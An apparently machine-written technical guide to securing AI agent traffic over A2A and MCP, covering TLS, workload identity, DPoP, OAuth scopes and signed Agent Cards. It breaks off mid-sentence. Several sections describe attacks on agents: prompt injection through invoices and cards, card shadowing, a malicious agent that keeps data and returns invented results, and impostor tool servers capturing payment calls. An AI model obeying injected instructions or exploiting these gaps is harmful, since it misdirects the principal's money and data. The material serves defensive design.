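# Securing communication between AI agents and services over gRPC, REST and WebSocket

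## How agents talk to each other over a network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, including which network requests to send. Agents query databases, call services that book or pay for things, and hand parts of a job to agents that other companies run. They communicate over channels. A channel is one network connection between two programs, together with its protocol and its protections. The protocols are chiefly HTTP with JSON, gRPC and WebSocket, which business software has used for years, so much of what engineers know about securing web services still applies. Engineers have less experience with requests that a model composes, often after reading text that strangers wrote.

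Much of this traffic follows two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call tools and read data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, distinguishes them by what the caller can see. An A2A caller gets a description of the other agent, a task number and a series of status reports, but never the other agent's tools, memory or model. An MCP caller gets a list of tools and picks one. Many programs use both. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report nearly half a billion downloads of their main software kits a month, and more than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

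### One purchase, three companies

For example, an employee of a manufacturing firm asks a purchasing agent to pay a supplier's bill for a batch of pumps, spending no more than 5,000 euros. The purchasing agent delegates the job to an invoice agent that the supplier runs. The invoice agent finds the bill, checks it against the order, and calls a payments tool server to move the money. A payment company that both firms use runs that server. Meanwhile, the employee follows progress on a dashboard in a web browser.

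The employee is the principal, the person on whose behalf the programs make requests. Each step from a caller to a callee is a hop. The job makes two hops after it leaves the purchasing agent, one to the invoice agent and one to the payments server. A separate connection links the browser to the purchasing agent.

The purchasing agent must first learn the invoice agent's address and what credentials it accepts. In A2A, it gets these from the invoice agent's Agent Card, a JSON document that lists an agent's name, skills, addresses and accepted authentication methods. JSON is a plain-text format for structured data. The supplier publishes the card at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, and the purchasing agent fetches it with an HTTP request. An HTTP request has a method such as GET or POST, a path, headers (named lines of metadata) and sometimes a body. The server responds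 with a status code, headers and a body.

HTTPS is HTTP running over the TLS protocol. When the connection opens, the supplier's server presents a certificate in which an authority the client already trusts vouches for the server's domain name. The two sides then agree on secret keys, encrypt everything that follows, and reject any data altered on the way. Ordinary TLS proves only the server's name, while in mutual TLS (mTLS) the client presents a certificate too.

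### One message in three forms

The card contains an ordered list of interfaces. Each entry gives a URL, a protocol version and a binding, which is a mapping of A2A's operations onto one kind of channel. Version 1.0 of A2A, which its developers froze on 12 March 2026, has three official bindings, and the client takes the first entry in the list that it can speak. To hand over the job, the purchasing agent performs the operation "send message", which looks like this in each binding:

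```
HTTP+JSON   POST /message:send
            body: the message, as JSON
JSON-RPC    POST /rpc
            body: {"method": "SendMessage", "params": ...}
gRPC        POST /<package>.A2AService/SendMessage
            body: the message, in binary
```

The HTTP+JSON binding follows REST, a style of web interface in which each request names a resource by URL and acts on it with an HTTP method. `GET /tasks/{id}` reads a task, and `POST /tasks/{id}:cancel` cancels it. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling a named method by sending a JSON message, here over HTTP. Every call goes to the same URL, and the name of the action is in the body. To let a partner read tasks but not cancel them, a firewall can therefore check the URL alone under REST, but has to parse each body under JSON-RPC.

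The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that offers several bindings to provide the same operations and accept the same authentication schemes on each. An operator who adds a check to one binding therefore has to add it to the others, since an attacker will try them all. The JSON bindings seem to be the usual starting point. Microsoft (2026) set its Agent Framework to prefer HTTP+JSON, with JSON-RPC as a fallback. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare recommends gRPC mainly for agents inside one cluster of machines.

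gRPC is a remote procedure call system that sends compact binary messages over HTTP/2. It needs HTTP/2 because that version of HTTP cuts traffic into small binary frames and labels each frame with a stream number, so that many calls can share one connection without waiting for each other. One gRPC call occupies one such stream. Its path names the service and the method, its headers carry key-value pairs that gRPC calls metadata (the credential among them), and its body carries one or more messages, each with its length in front. A final block of headers after the body, the trailers, reports whether the call succeeded. The messages use Protocol Buffers, an encoding that identifies fields by number according to a schema that both sides hold. Either side can send a single message or a continuing stream of them, and both can stream at once.

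In *A gRPC transport for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), Moreno and Roth of Google Cloud claim that this encoding makes messages up to ten times smaller than JSON. That is a vendor's figure for its own technology, and agents that mostly exchange prose would probably save much less. Web pages cannot use native gRPC, because browsers don't let a page's scripts control HTTP/2 frames or read the trailers. Developers who want gRPC in a page use a variant called gRPC-Web, usually with a proxy that translates it. The purchasing agent therefore needs some other channel to the employee's dashboard.

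### Waiting for the result

Paying a bill can take seconds or, if a human has to approve it, hours. By default, the A2A "send message" call does not return until the task finishes or needs input, and a connection that sits idle for hours tends to time out. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and then poll, repeating a "get task" request until the status changes. It can also register a webhook, which is a URL of its own where the invoice agent sends an HTTP POST with each update, or keep one connection open and receive updates as they happen.

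In the two JSON bindings, that last option uses Server-Sent Events (SSE), a one-way stream of messages from server to client over an open HTTP response. The purchasing agent sends a normal POST. The invoice agent answers with the content type `text/event-stream` and, instead of finishing the response, keeps adding short blocks of text. Each block begins with `data:` and here contains a JSON object. In A2A, the first block describes the task, later ones report status changes or deliver results, and the stream closes when the task completes, fails, is cancelled or is rejected. In the gRPC binding, the same updates arrive as a gRPC stream.

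With the webhook, unlike the other two, the invoice agent calls the purchasing agent. This creates two openings for attack: the purchasing agent, until now a client, has to run a server that accepts calls from outside, and the invoice agent has to send requests to an address that another company chose.

### Calling the payments tool

The invoice agent reaches the payments server over MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), MCP has two standard transports. With stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text. With Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process that clients reach over HTTP, and this is what the payments company uses. All messages are JSON-RPC, and each one is a separate POST to a single address:

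```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer <token>
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice",
            "arguments": {"invoice": "P-118", "eur": 4200}, ...}}
```

The token in the third line is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The server can answer with one JSON object or with an SSE stream that serves only this request and ends with the result. If the client closes the stream early, the server must treat that as a cancellation. The method and tool names appear in both the headers and the body. Including them in the headers lets intermediaries route and inspect a call without parsing JSON. The body remains authoritative, however, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable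 HTTP* (2026) requires a server that reads the body to reject a request if the names in the headers and body don't match.

If the payments server needs more input, such as confirmation of the amount, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the invoice agent cannot confirm this on the buyer's behalf, it can put its A2A task into a state that signals a need for authorisation. This passes the question back to the purchasing agent, which passes it to the employee.

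The version date in the example identifies the current revision of MCP, which removed the protocol's own sessions, among other changes. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision. An earlier post, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), describes a remote MCP server as now no different from any other HTTP workload, so the ordinary tools for hosting and protecting web services apply to it.

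Neither gRPC nor WebSocket is a standard MCP transport, but developers may build custom transports if they keep the JSON-RPC message format. Some gRPC users, including Spotify, have experimented with MCP over gRPC internally. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, has named WebSocket and gRPC as candidates for pluggable transports. In A2A, WebSocket appears only in an example of a custom binding.

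### The dashboard

The employee's browser needs to receive updates and send instructions, such as "stop" or "approve", at any moment. WebSocket suits this because it keeps a two-way connection open. To start one, the browser sends an HTTP GET request with the header `Upgrade: websocket` and a random value. The server replies with status 101, "Switching Protocols", and a second value that it computes from the first. This exchange shows that the server supports WebSocket, but it does not identify the user. The connection then stops carrying HTTP, and either side can send a message at any time.

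A browser's opening WebSocket request carries the cookies it would normally send to that site and an `Origin` header, which gives the scheme, host and port of the page that triggered the request. A script in the page cannot add an `Authorization` header, so dashboards generally rely on a cookie or send a token in the first message. Later messages have no headers, so the server must keep its own record of who is using each connection.

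| Channel | Direction | Lifetime | Encoding | Where the credential travels | Can a web page open it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP with JSON (REST or JSON-RPC) | Request, then response | One exchange | JSON text | A header or cookie on every request | Yes |
| SSE | Server to client | Until the response ends | Text events, usually with JSON inside | The request that opens the stream | Yes |
| gRPC | Either way, or both at once | One call, on a connection that many calls share | Protocol Buffers (binary) | Metadata on every call, or a client certificate | No, only gRPC-Web |
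| WebSocket | Both ways at any time | Until one side closes it | Text or binary, in a format the application chooses | The opening request or the first message | Yes |

The credential column matters most for security. With plain HTTP and single gRPC calls, the server receives a credential with each request and can refuse the next request as soon as the credential expires. On an SSE stream or a WebSocket connection, the server usually checks the credential only once, at the start, so the connection may stay open after the client's permission has ended.

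### What a secure channel provides

A "secure" connection can mean any of four things. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the messages, and integrity means that nobody can change them undetected. Authentication establishes who is at the other end. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Even after the invoice agent proves that it belongs to the supplier, the payments server must still check whether the supplier is allowed to take 4,200 euros from this buyer today.

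TLS encrypts traffic, protects its integrity and authenticates the server. Mutual TLS also authenticates the client. A2A requires encrypted connections in production and requires servers to authenticate every request. Under A2A, a caller without a valid credential gets HTTP status 401 (`UNAUTHENTICATED` in gRPC), while one with a valid credential but insufficient permission gets 403 (`PERMISSION_DENIED`). The A2A Protocol specification lets whoever builds the server decide what each caller is permitted to do. MCP has a more detailed authorisation scheme, but as Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledge, it assumes that a person approves access in a browser, and a growing share of callers are agents acting for a user who isn't present.

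TLS also protects only one hop at a time. The invoice agent decrypts everything the purchasing agent sends and then writes a new request to the payments server, so the amount can change inside the invoice agent even when TLS works correctly on both connections.

### Four attackers

A network outsider, who holds no valid credential, may sit on the path between two of the companies and try to read or alter traffic, or may find the payments server's address and start sending requests. TLS protects against eavesdropping and tampering, and authenticating every request lets the server reject the outsider's calls. The outsider can succeed only if an operator has omitted or misconfigured one of these protections.

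If the employee opens a malicious web page in a second tab, its script runs on a machine inside the firm's network. The script can make the browser send requests to the dashboard's server, or to a program that listens only on loopback, the address a machine uses to reach itself. The browser may attach the employee's cookies, so the request appears to come from the right machine with the right credential, and the `Origin` header may be the only sign of the attack. The transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) require servers to check that header on all incoming connections and answer an invalid value with status 403. This is partly to stop DNS rebinding, in which an attacker repoints a domain name at the victim's own machine. The rules only recommend authentication, so a server that meets just the minimum requirements is rather exposed to other local programs.

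Encryption and authentication do not protect against a malicious agent with genuine credentials. The supplier might be dishonest, or an intruder might have taken over its invoice agent. With a valid certificate and token, that agent could request 4,900 euros instead of 4,200, or try the token on another service. The buyer cannot inspect the agent for warning signs because A2A is designed to hide its inner workings. Protection has to come from authorisation narrow enough to block such requests. A payments server would catch the inflated charge if it compared the request with the bill the employee approved, but not if it checked only the token or only the 5,000-euro ceiling.

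The remaining attacker needs only a way to put text in front of an honest agent, not a position on the network or a credential. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an invoice, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows it as though it came from the employee. Agent Cards can also be used this way, and Ghumare relays two cases from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "context poisoning", the descriptions and sample prompts in a card carry instructions into the reading agent's prompt. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the URL. A digital signature on the card can expose the altered copy, but it doesn't protect against poisoned text that the genuine publisher wrote. Once the purchasing agent follows the injected instruction, it sends the harmful request itself, over an encrypted channel and with its own valid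 credential, so checks on the connection will find nothing wrong. The defence at the network level is therefore to restrict what the agent can do regardless of what it has read, for instance with a list of approved payees that the payments server enforces and the agent cannot edit.

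## Authenticating the agent at the other end

Peer authentication is the process by which a program establishes who is at the other end of a channel. The peer presents a name, and the program checks evidence that only the rightful holder of that name should be able to produce, such as a signature from a private key. How much this proves depends on what the name refers to. When a request from the purchasing agent reaches the supplier, the question "who sent this?" has four correct answers:

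- The machine is the physical or virtual computer that the request came from.
- The workload is the software running there for a particular purpose, in this case the manufacturer's purchasing service.
- The agent is the combination of model, instructions and tools that chose to send the request.
- The principal is the employee who wants to pay the bill.

One machine can run many workloads, one workload can host several agents, and one agent may act for hundreds of employees in a day. An engineer who treats these as a single identity tends to write rules such as "accept anything from the manufacturer's server", which also accepts requests from a forgotten test script on that server.

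### What each credential proves

| Mechanism | What the peer must have | Which of the four it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Server TLS | The private key for a domain's certificate | The machine or service that answers for the domain, and nothing about the caller |
| API key | A fixed secret string | None directly. The server looks up the account to which it issued the key |
| Bearer token | A token, usually short-lived | None directly. The token may name a principal and a client program, but anyone can be carrying it |
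| Mutual TLS | A private key on each side | Whatever the certificates name, usually a machine or a workload |
| Workload identity | A short-lived certificate or key-bound token from the platform that runs the software | The workload |

An API key works like a password for software. If two teams use the same key in their agents, the server treats both agents as one customer. Bearer tokens usually come from OAuth, the web's standard for delegated access. An authorisation server issues the token to a client program, often after a user has consented. Such a token may correctly name the principal even when a thief is presenting it.

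None of the mechanisms in the table proves which agent is calling. They predate agents, and at most they identify the software that contains the agent.

### A mutual TLS handshake

Suppose the purchasing agent opens a connection to the invoice agent, and the supplier requires mutual TLS. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the handshake goes as follows:

1. The purchasing agent sends a random value and its half of a key exchange.
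2. The invoice agent replies with its own random value and its own half. Both sides can now compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot, and they encrypt everything from here on.
3. The invoice agent requests a client certificate and sends its own. It adds a `CertificateVerify` message, which is a signature over the whole exchange so far, and a `Finished` message, a checksum that depends on the shared secret.
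4. The purchasing agent checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and covers the domain it meant to reach, and that the signature and checksum are correct.
5. The purchasing agent sends its own certificate, `CertificateVerify` and `Finished` messages.
6. The invoice agent makes the equivalent checks and looks up the name in the certificate among its customers. Only then does it process an A2A request.

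An agent proves its identity by signing with the private key that matches its certificate. The certificate alone is not enough, because it is public and anyone can present it. The signature covers both random values, so an attacker cannot record it and replay it on another connection. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) includes this proof of possession in its definition of mutual TLS. It also notes that TLS versions before 1.3 send the client's certificate unencrypted, which lets an observer track the client.

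The lookup in the last step is safe only if the server limits which certificate authorities it trusts. Otherwise, an attacker might obtain a certificate in the manufacturer's name from another trusted authority. Campbell and colleagues, writing about authorisation servers, recommend accepting only a limited number of authorities whose issuing policies the operator has judged adequate. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent could accept the manufacturer's name only in certificates from the manufacturer's own authority.

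Mutual TLS suits programs better than people. A browser that receives a certificate request typically interrupts the user with a selection window, so the employee's dashboard needs another method. The handshake authenticates whatever program terminates the TLS connection. If that is a load balancer in front of the invoice agent, the agent depends on the load balancer to pass along the client's name accurately.

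### Identifying the workload

If an administrator gives the purchasing agent its certificate by hand, the private key tends to sit in a file for a year or more. Workload identity systems issue the certificate automatically and tie it to the software that is running.

The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing`. When the purchasing service starts, it requests credentials from a small program on the same machine. That program checks attributes of the service, such as the user account it runs under or the container image it came from, against rules an administrator registered earlier. If they match, the service receives a certificate containing its SPIFFE name, or a signed token. These credentials often last about an hour, and the system renews them automatically. The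 service can use the certificate in the handshake above. The identity is only as trustworthy as the checks, because an attacker who can start a process that matches the rules gets the same name.

The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, is extending the idea across systems run by different organisations. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, 2026) defines a Workload Identity Token, a signed JSON document that names a workload and binds a public key to that name. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the matching private key. The WIMSE documents are still drafts.

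*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies WIMSE and OAuth to agents and defines no new protocol. The working group had adopted the draft by September 2026. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the March version classes agents as workloads, gives each exactly one identifier, and calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". SecureW2's headline goes too far, because the draft is informational and is not binding.

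### Shared, copied and altered agents

Treating an agent as a workload lets companies use tools they already have. It works less well when agents and workloads don't correspond one to one.

Suppose the manufacturer runs a second agent in the same process as the purchasing agent, to answer staff questions about contracts. Both can read the same memory and use the same private key, so the supplier cannot tell them apart. If an attacker takes over the second agent through a poisoned contract, the attacker can send payment requests under the purchasing agent's name. A header naming the calling agent would not help, because code in that process can write either name. The manufacturer needs to run the agents in separate processes or containers, each without access to the other's key. Where that is impractical, it is safer to treat the pair as one agent and grant it only the permissions that the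 less trustworthy agent should have.

At the end of the month, the manufacturer might start a hundred copies of the purchasing agent for a few minutes each. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defined a workload as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose", which would make each copy a separate workload. The revised draft (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) allows a workload to consist of one or more running instances, so all hundred copies can be one workload. The newer definition seems better for this case, since the supplier can write a single rule for all of them. Each copy should still have its own private key and certificate under the shared name. The logs can then show which copy sent a request, and an intruder who steals one key doesn't obtain the others.

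An agent is hardest to authenticate when its operator replaces the model or rewrites the prompt, because its name and certificate stay valid. With ordinary software this is useful, since partners don't have to approve every release. But a few changed lines in a prompt can alter which requests an agent accepts, and the buyer's earlier tests apply only to the old agent. One possible remedy is remote attestation, in which the platform measures the software it is running and signs the result. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page lists a March 2026 proposal to carry such evidence inside workload identity tokens. If the measurement included the prompt and the model file, a partner could detect a change but not tell whether the new agent behaves well. Many agents also call a model that another company hosts, in which case the platform could probably measure only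 the model name in the agent's settings.

Workload identity also leaves out the principal. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) discuss what is needed to bind an agent's identity to its owner's. Even such a binding would identify the manufacturer more readily than the particular employee.

### Stolen tokens

Many agents authenticate with bearer tokens instead of certificates. Suppose a developer at the supplier turns on detailed logging, and the token that the invoice agent sends to the payments server ends up in a log file. Anyone who reads the file can call `pay_invoice` from any machine, with the token's permissions, until the token expires. The payments server will record the invoice agent as the caller. TLS on the original connection doesn't prevent this, because the thief opens a new one.

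Tokens leak in ways that careful operators don't foresee. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, cite Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, along with a parser bug at Cloudflare and a theft of tokens involving GitHub. A dishonest service can also replay a token that a client sent to it. Issuers can prevent this by restricting each token to one service, called its audience, but Fett and colleagues report that this is too cumbersome for many deployments.

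A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that its rightful holder keeps. Campbell and colleagues' version, published as RFC 8705, relies on mutual TLS. When the invoice agent requests a token, it presents its certificate to the authorisation server, which places a hash of the certificate in the token:

```
"cnf": {"x5t#S256": "<SHA-256 hash of the client's certificate>"}
```

The payments server hashes the certificate on the current connection and compares the two values. If they differ, it rejects the request with status 401 and the error `invalid_token`. The thief has the token from the log but cannot complete a handshake with the agent's certificate. The payments server doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, because it uses the certificate only as proof that the sender has the right key.

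Binding tokens to client certificates has two practical drawbacks. The server must request a certificate during the TLS handshake, before it receives any token, so operators usually require mutual TLS for a whole host and port. A token also stops working when the client renews its certificate, so an agent with hourly certificates must fetch new tokens at least every hour.

DPoP, published as RFC 9449, needs no client certificate. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server binds the token to the public key. With each HTTP request the client sends the token and a freshly signed proof, which decodes to something like this:

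```
header   {"typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256",
          "jwk": <the client's public key>}
payload  {"jti": <unique identifier>,
          "htm": "POST",
          "htu": <address of the payments server>,
          "iat": <time of signing>,
          "ath": <hash of the access token>}
```

The payments server verifies the signature with the public key in the header. It then checks that the method and address match the request, that the proof is recent, that the hash matches the token, and that the token is bound to the same key. A thief with only the token cannot produce a valid proof. One who has also copied a proof can reuse it only with the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the server accepts it. Servers can prevent this reuse by remembering each `jti` value and rejecting repeats, although this is difficult when many servers behind one address share no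 memory.

A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request. This matters more for MCP than for a REST interface because all MCP tool calls share the same HTTP method and URL, so a proof copied from a harmless lookup would also match a payment request. TLS normally stops outsiders from copying proofs in transit, but a server that accepts DPoP for MCP still has good reason to accept each proof only once.

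Someone who controls the client can also sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued.

Neither method helps if an attacker controls what the rightful holder does. Malicious code inside a client can have requests signed even when it cannot extract the key. Prompt injection has much the same effect, since the agent's own client software attaches a genuine proof to the harmful request. DPoP shows that the sender has the key to which the issuer bound the token, but it does not authenticate the client, so the server must learn from the token or the issuer whose key that is.

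### What the Agent Card declares

In A2A, the purchasing agent learns which of these credentials it needs from the invoice agent's card. The card's `securitySchemes` field can list API keys, HTTP authentication (which includes bearer tokens), OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a login layer on top of OAuth) and mutual TLS. The `securityRequirements` field specifies what a caller must present. Individual skills can have their own requirements, so the invoice agent could require stronger credentials to settle a bill than to look one up. The HTTP entry can name any registered authentication scheme, including DPoP, which has no entry of its own.

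The A2A Protocol specification leaves the client to obtain credentials "out-of-band", meaning outside the protocol. For OAuth, the agent card can give the address where the client requests tokens, but somebody usually has to register the client there first. For mutual TLS, the card has only an optional plain-text description, with no field for the certificate authorities that the server accepts. Although A2A makes an unfamiliar agent easy to find, people at the two companies have to agree on those authorities before the agents can exchange their first message.

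The specification also recommends, but does not require, that clients validate the server's TLS certificate. A client that skips this step may send its credential to an impostor server.

### Signed cards and unverified skills

The purchasing agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust the supplier's agent. *Card Signing*, in the documentation of the agent framework AG2, points out that someone who substitutes the card can redirect calls, as in shadowing, and can also remove an authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

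A2A lets publishers sign their agent cards. The publisher removes the `signatures` field and certain default values, then puts the remaining JSON into a canonical form with fixed property order and spacing, so the same content always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes and attaches the signature with a key identifier, `kid`, and optionally `jku`, the address of a file containing the public key. The client rebuilds the canonical form, finds the public key and checks the signature.

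Signing and verifying cards are both optional. The A2A specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but does not require publishers to sign. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately. A2A's own software development kits include functions for both, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but developers still have to connect them.

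A client that verifies signatures must also decide which keys to trust. The `jku` address arrives with the card, so an attacker who substitutes the card can sign the replacement with their own key and supply an address that serves it, and the signature will be valid. A valid signature is therefore useful only if the client already has a reason to trust the key. For example, the client may keep a list of keys for known suppliers, which the specification permits. It could instead require `jku` to point to the supplier's own domain, but this adds little protection beyond HTTPS if the client fetches the card directly from that domain. Signatures are most valuable when a card reaches the client through a registry or another intermediary.

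Even a signature made with the right key proves only who published the card. The publisher writes every part of a skill's entry, including its name, description, tags and example prompts, and nobody else checks them. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, describes how an agent could exploit this without breaking any rules. The agent publishes a signed card advertising a skill in a sensitive field. A client selects it on that basis, authenticates and sends confidential data. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, and the protocol registers no error.

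Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party examine the skill and sign a statement that ties it to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. Clients would require this statement before delegating sensitive tasks, and would take the examiner's key from their own configuration, never from a `jku` address in the card. The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches formal models for counterexamples. Alloy found a counterexample under A2A's existing protections, and adding the statement removed it. They acknowledge that the statement would not guarantee how the agent behaves at run time. It would also go out of date whenever the operator changed the model or prompt, and someone would have to run an examining body that competing companies trust.

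### Tool calls that reach the wrong provider

A client can authenticate every peer correctly and still send a request to the wrong one. MCP clients often connect to several servers at once, and two servers may offer tools with the same name. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an attacker controls one of them.

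Their client had to authorise a merchant's payment through a bank-approved provider. The client was connected to both the approved provider's server and a malicious one, which offered a tool with the same name and returned convincing "approved" responses. The attacker could make its server visible to the client, but could not break into machines, defeat encryption or intercept traffic. The researchers ran seven conditions of 100 trials each and counted the calls that went to the attacker.

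| How the client chose | Condition | Calls to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First server in a fixed configuration | Approved provider listed first | 0 |
| First server in a fixed configuration | Attacker listed first | 100 |
| First server in a registry directory | File names put the approved provider first | 0 |
| First server in a registry directory | File names put the attacker first | 100 |
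| Best match between task and tool description | Approved provider's description has the trust cues | 0 |
| Best match between task and tool description | Attacker's description has the trust cues | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker copied the description | 52 |

The test client chose tools by fixed rules rather than with a language model, so six of the conditions repeated the same calculation 100 times, and 52 is about what tossing a coin would produce. The experiment shows that a tool's name does not determine which company receives the call, and that an attacker can get the call by writing a better description. It doesn't estimate how often deployed agents call an impostor's tool. A language model would probably be less predictable than the test client, and might reject some impostors and accept others.

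Both servers communicated with the client over stdio, so TLS played no part. Mutual TLS alone would not have changed the result, because each server would have proved its own name and the client would still have chosen between them by list order or description. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest, as future work, making the provider part of a tool's identity and having clients verify it with certificates or signatures. Developers can already take a simpler approach by having the client store each tool under both the server's authenticated name and the tool's name. For sensitive actions, the operator can fix the permitted pair in settings that the model cannot edit. The invoice agent would then send `pay_invoice` calls only to the payments company's server, however persuasively another server described a tool of the same name.

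## Authorising a request across several agents

When a `pay_invoice` call reaches the right payments server from the genuine invoice agent, the server still has to decide whether to move the money. Authorisation is that decision: whether a particular caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource for a particular principal. The invoice agent might send any of these calls:

- 4,200 euros to the supplier for bill P-118, as the employee approved
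- 4,900 euros for the same bill, because the supplier is dishonest
- 4,200 euros to an unfamiliar account, because someone hid new bank details in a scanned delivery note and the model believed them

All of them arrive over the same channel with the same valid credential, so authentication cannot distinguish them. Nobody at the three companies wants the payment to the unfamiliar account. The invoice agent acts as a confused deputy when it sends that payment, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Attackers usually confuse conventional software with a specially crafted parameter or link, but they can confuse an agent with ordinary prose.

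### Scope and audience

OAuth limits a token mainly by scope and audience. The scope is a list of short strings, such as `invoices:read` or `invoices:pay`, that name the kinds of action the token permits. The audience is the service the authorisation server issued the token for. A token with scope `invoices:read` and the payments server as its audience lets the holder look up invoices there, but not pay them or look up anything at the bank.

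When one token combines several scopes and audiences, every scope applies at every service, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes as a Cartesian product. An agent that wants to read bills at the payments company and make transfers at the bank should therefore request two tokens, because a combined token might also let it make transfers at the payments company.

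Even a well-chosen scope such as `invoices:pay` is coarse. It covers every bill, amount and payee, so it permits all three calls above. To distinguish between them, the payments server needs more detail, either in the token or in its own records.

### How an agent gets a token for one server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. MCP programs that support it over HTTP should follow an OAuth-based scheme, while those using stdio should take credentials from their environment. Suppose the supplier is connecting its invoice agent to the payments server for the first time, and one of its accountants is at a browser to approve the connection.

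1. The agent calls the payments server without a token. The server replies with status 401 and a header that gives the address of a metadata document and, ideally, the scopes that the call needs.
2. The agent fetches the document, which lists one or more authorisation servers, and chooses one.
3. The agent fetches that authorisation server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and requesting tokens.
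4. The agent generates a random secret and opens the accountant's browser at the login address. The link contains the agent's client ID, a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants, and a `resource` parameter with the address of the payments server.
5. The accountant logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived authorisation code.
6. The agent sends the code, the original secret and the same `resource` value to the authorisation server, which returns an access token.
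7. The agent repeats its call with the token in the `Authorization` header.

This use of a secret and its hash is called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code on its way back through the browser cannot exchange it for a token without the secret. An MCP client must stop if the authorisation server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, an agent can find the right authorisation server in two fetches, without a configuration file or a copied password. But the agent learns the authorisation server's address from the server it is about to call, which may be malicious. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires clients to check that the issuer named in the authorisation server's metadata is identical to the one they used to build the metadata's address. This check stops `attacker.example` from publishing metadata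 in the name of `honest.example`, but a malicious tool server can still list an authorisation server that an attacker runs under its own name.

The resulting token might decode to this:

```
{"iss": "https://login.payments.example",
 "sub": "accountant-22",
 "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
 "scope": "invoices:read",
 "exp": <ten minutes from now>}
```

The payments server checks that the token is genuine and current, that `aud` contains its own address, and that the scope covers the requested tool. It must reject a token issued for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding tokens to an audience works only when the authorisation server supports it. Clients have to send the `resource` parameter regardless, but an older authorisation server may ignore it and issue the same general-purpose token for every service. The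 payments server must then confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the call.

If the agent later calls `pay_invoice` with this token, the server should return status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the call requires. The agent then asks for a new token, usually with the accountant's approval. It should request its earlier scopes as well as the new ones, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. But permissions then accumulate, and after one payment the agent may send a token that includes `invoices:pay` with every lookup, even lookups that return text an attacker wrote. A cautious developer could keep a separate token for payments and have the client software attach it only to payment calls.

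### Why servers must not pass tokens on

To move the money, the payments server has to call a bank's API. It must act as an OAuth client of the bank and obtain a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. MCP forbids token passthrough, which here would mean copying the invoice agent's token into the request to the bank, even though that would take the least code.

A copied token can work only if one of the two services does not check audiences. Either the bank accepts tokens issued for the payments server, or the payments server accepts tokens issued for the bank. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes the risks. An agent that holds a token the bank accepts can call the bank directly and avoid the payments server's rate limits and spending checks. A thief with a stolen bank token can use the payments server as a relay. The bank's logs may attribute a transfer to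 the wrong program, which makes fraud harder to investigate.

But under the ban, the new token sent to the bank identifies the payments server, so the bank can no longer tell which customer asked for the transfer unless someone adds that information.

### The consent-cookie attack

Some MCP servers are proxies that put an MCP interface in front of another company's API. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to an online accounting service. The proxy has registered with that service once and uses the same client ID for all of its users. The accounting service therefore cannot distinguish between the different agents that connect through the proxy. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

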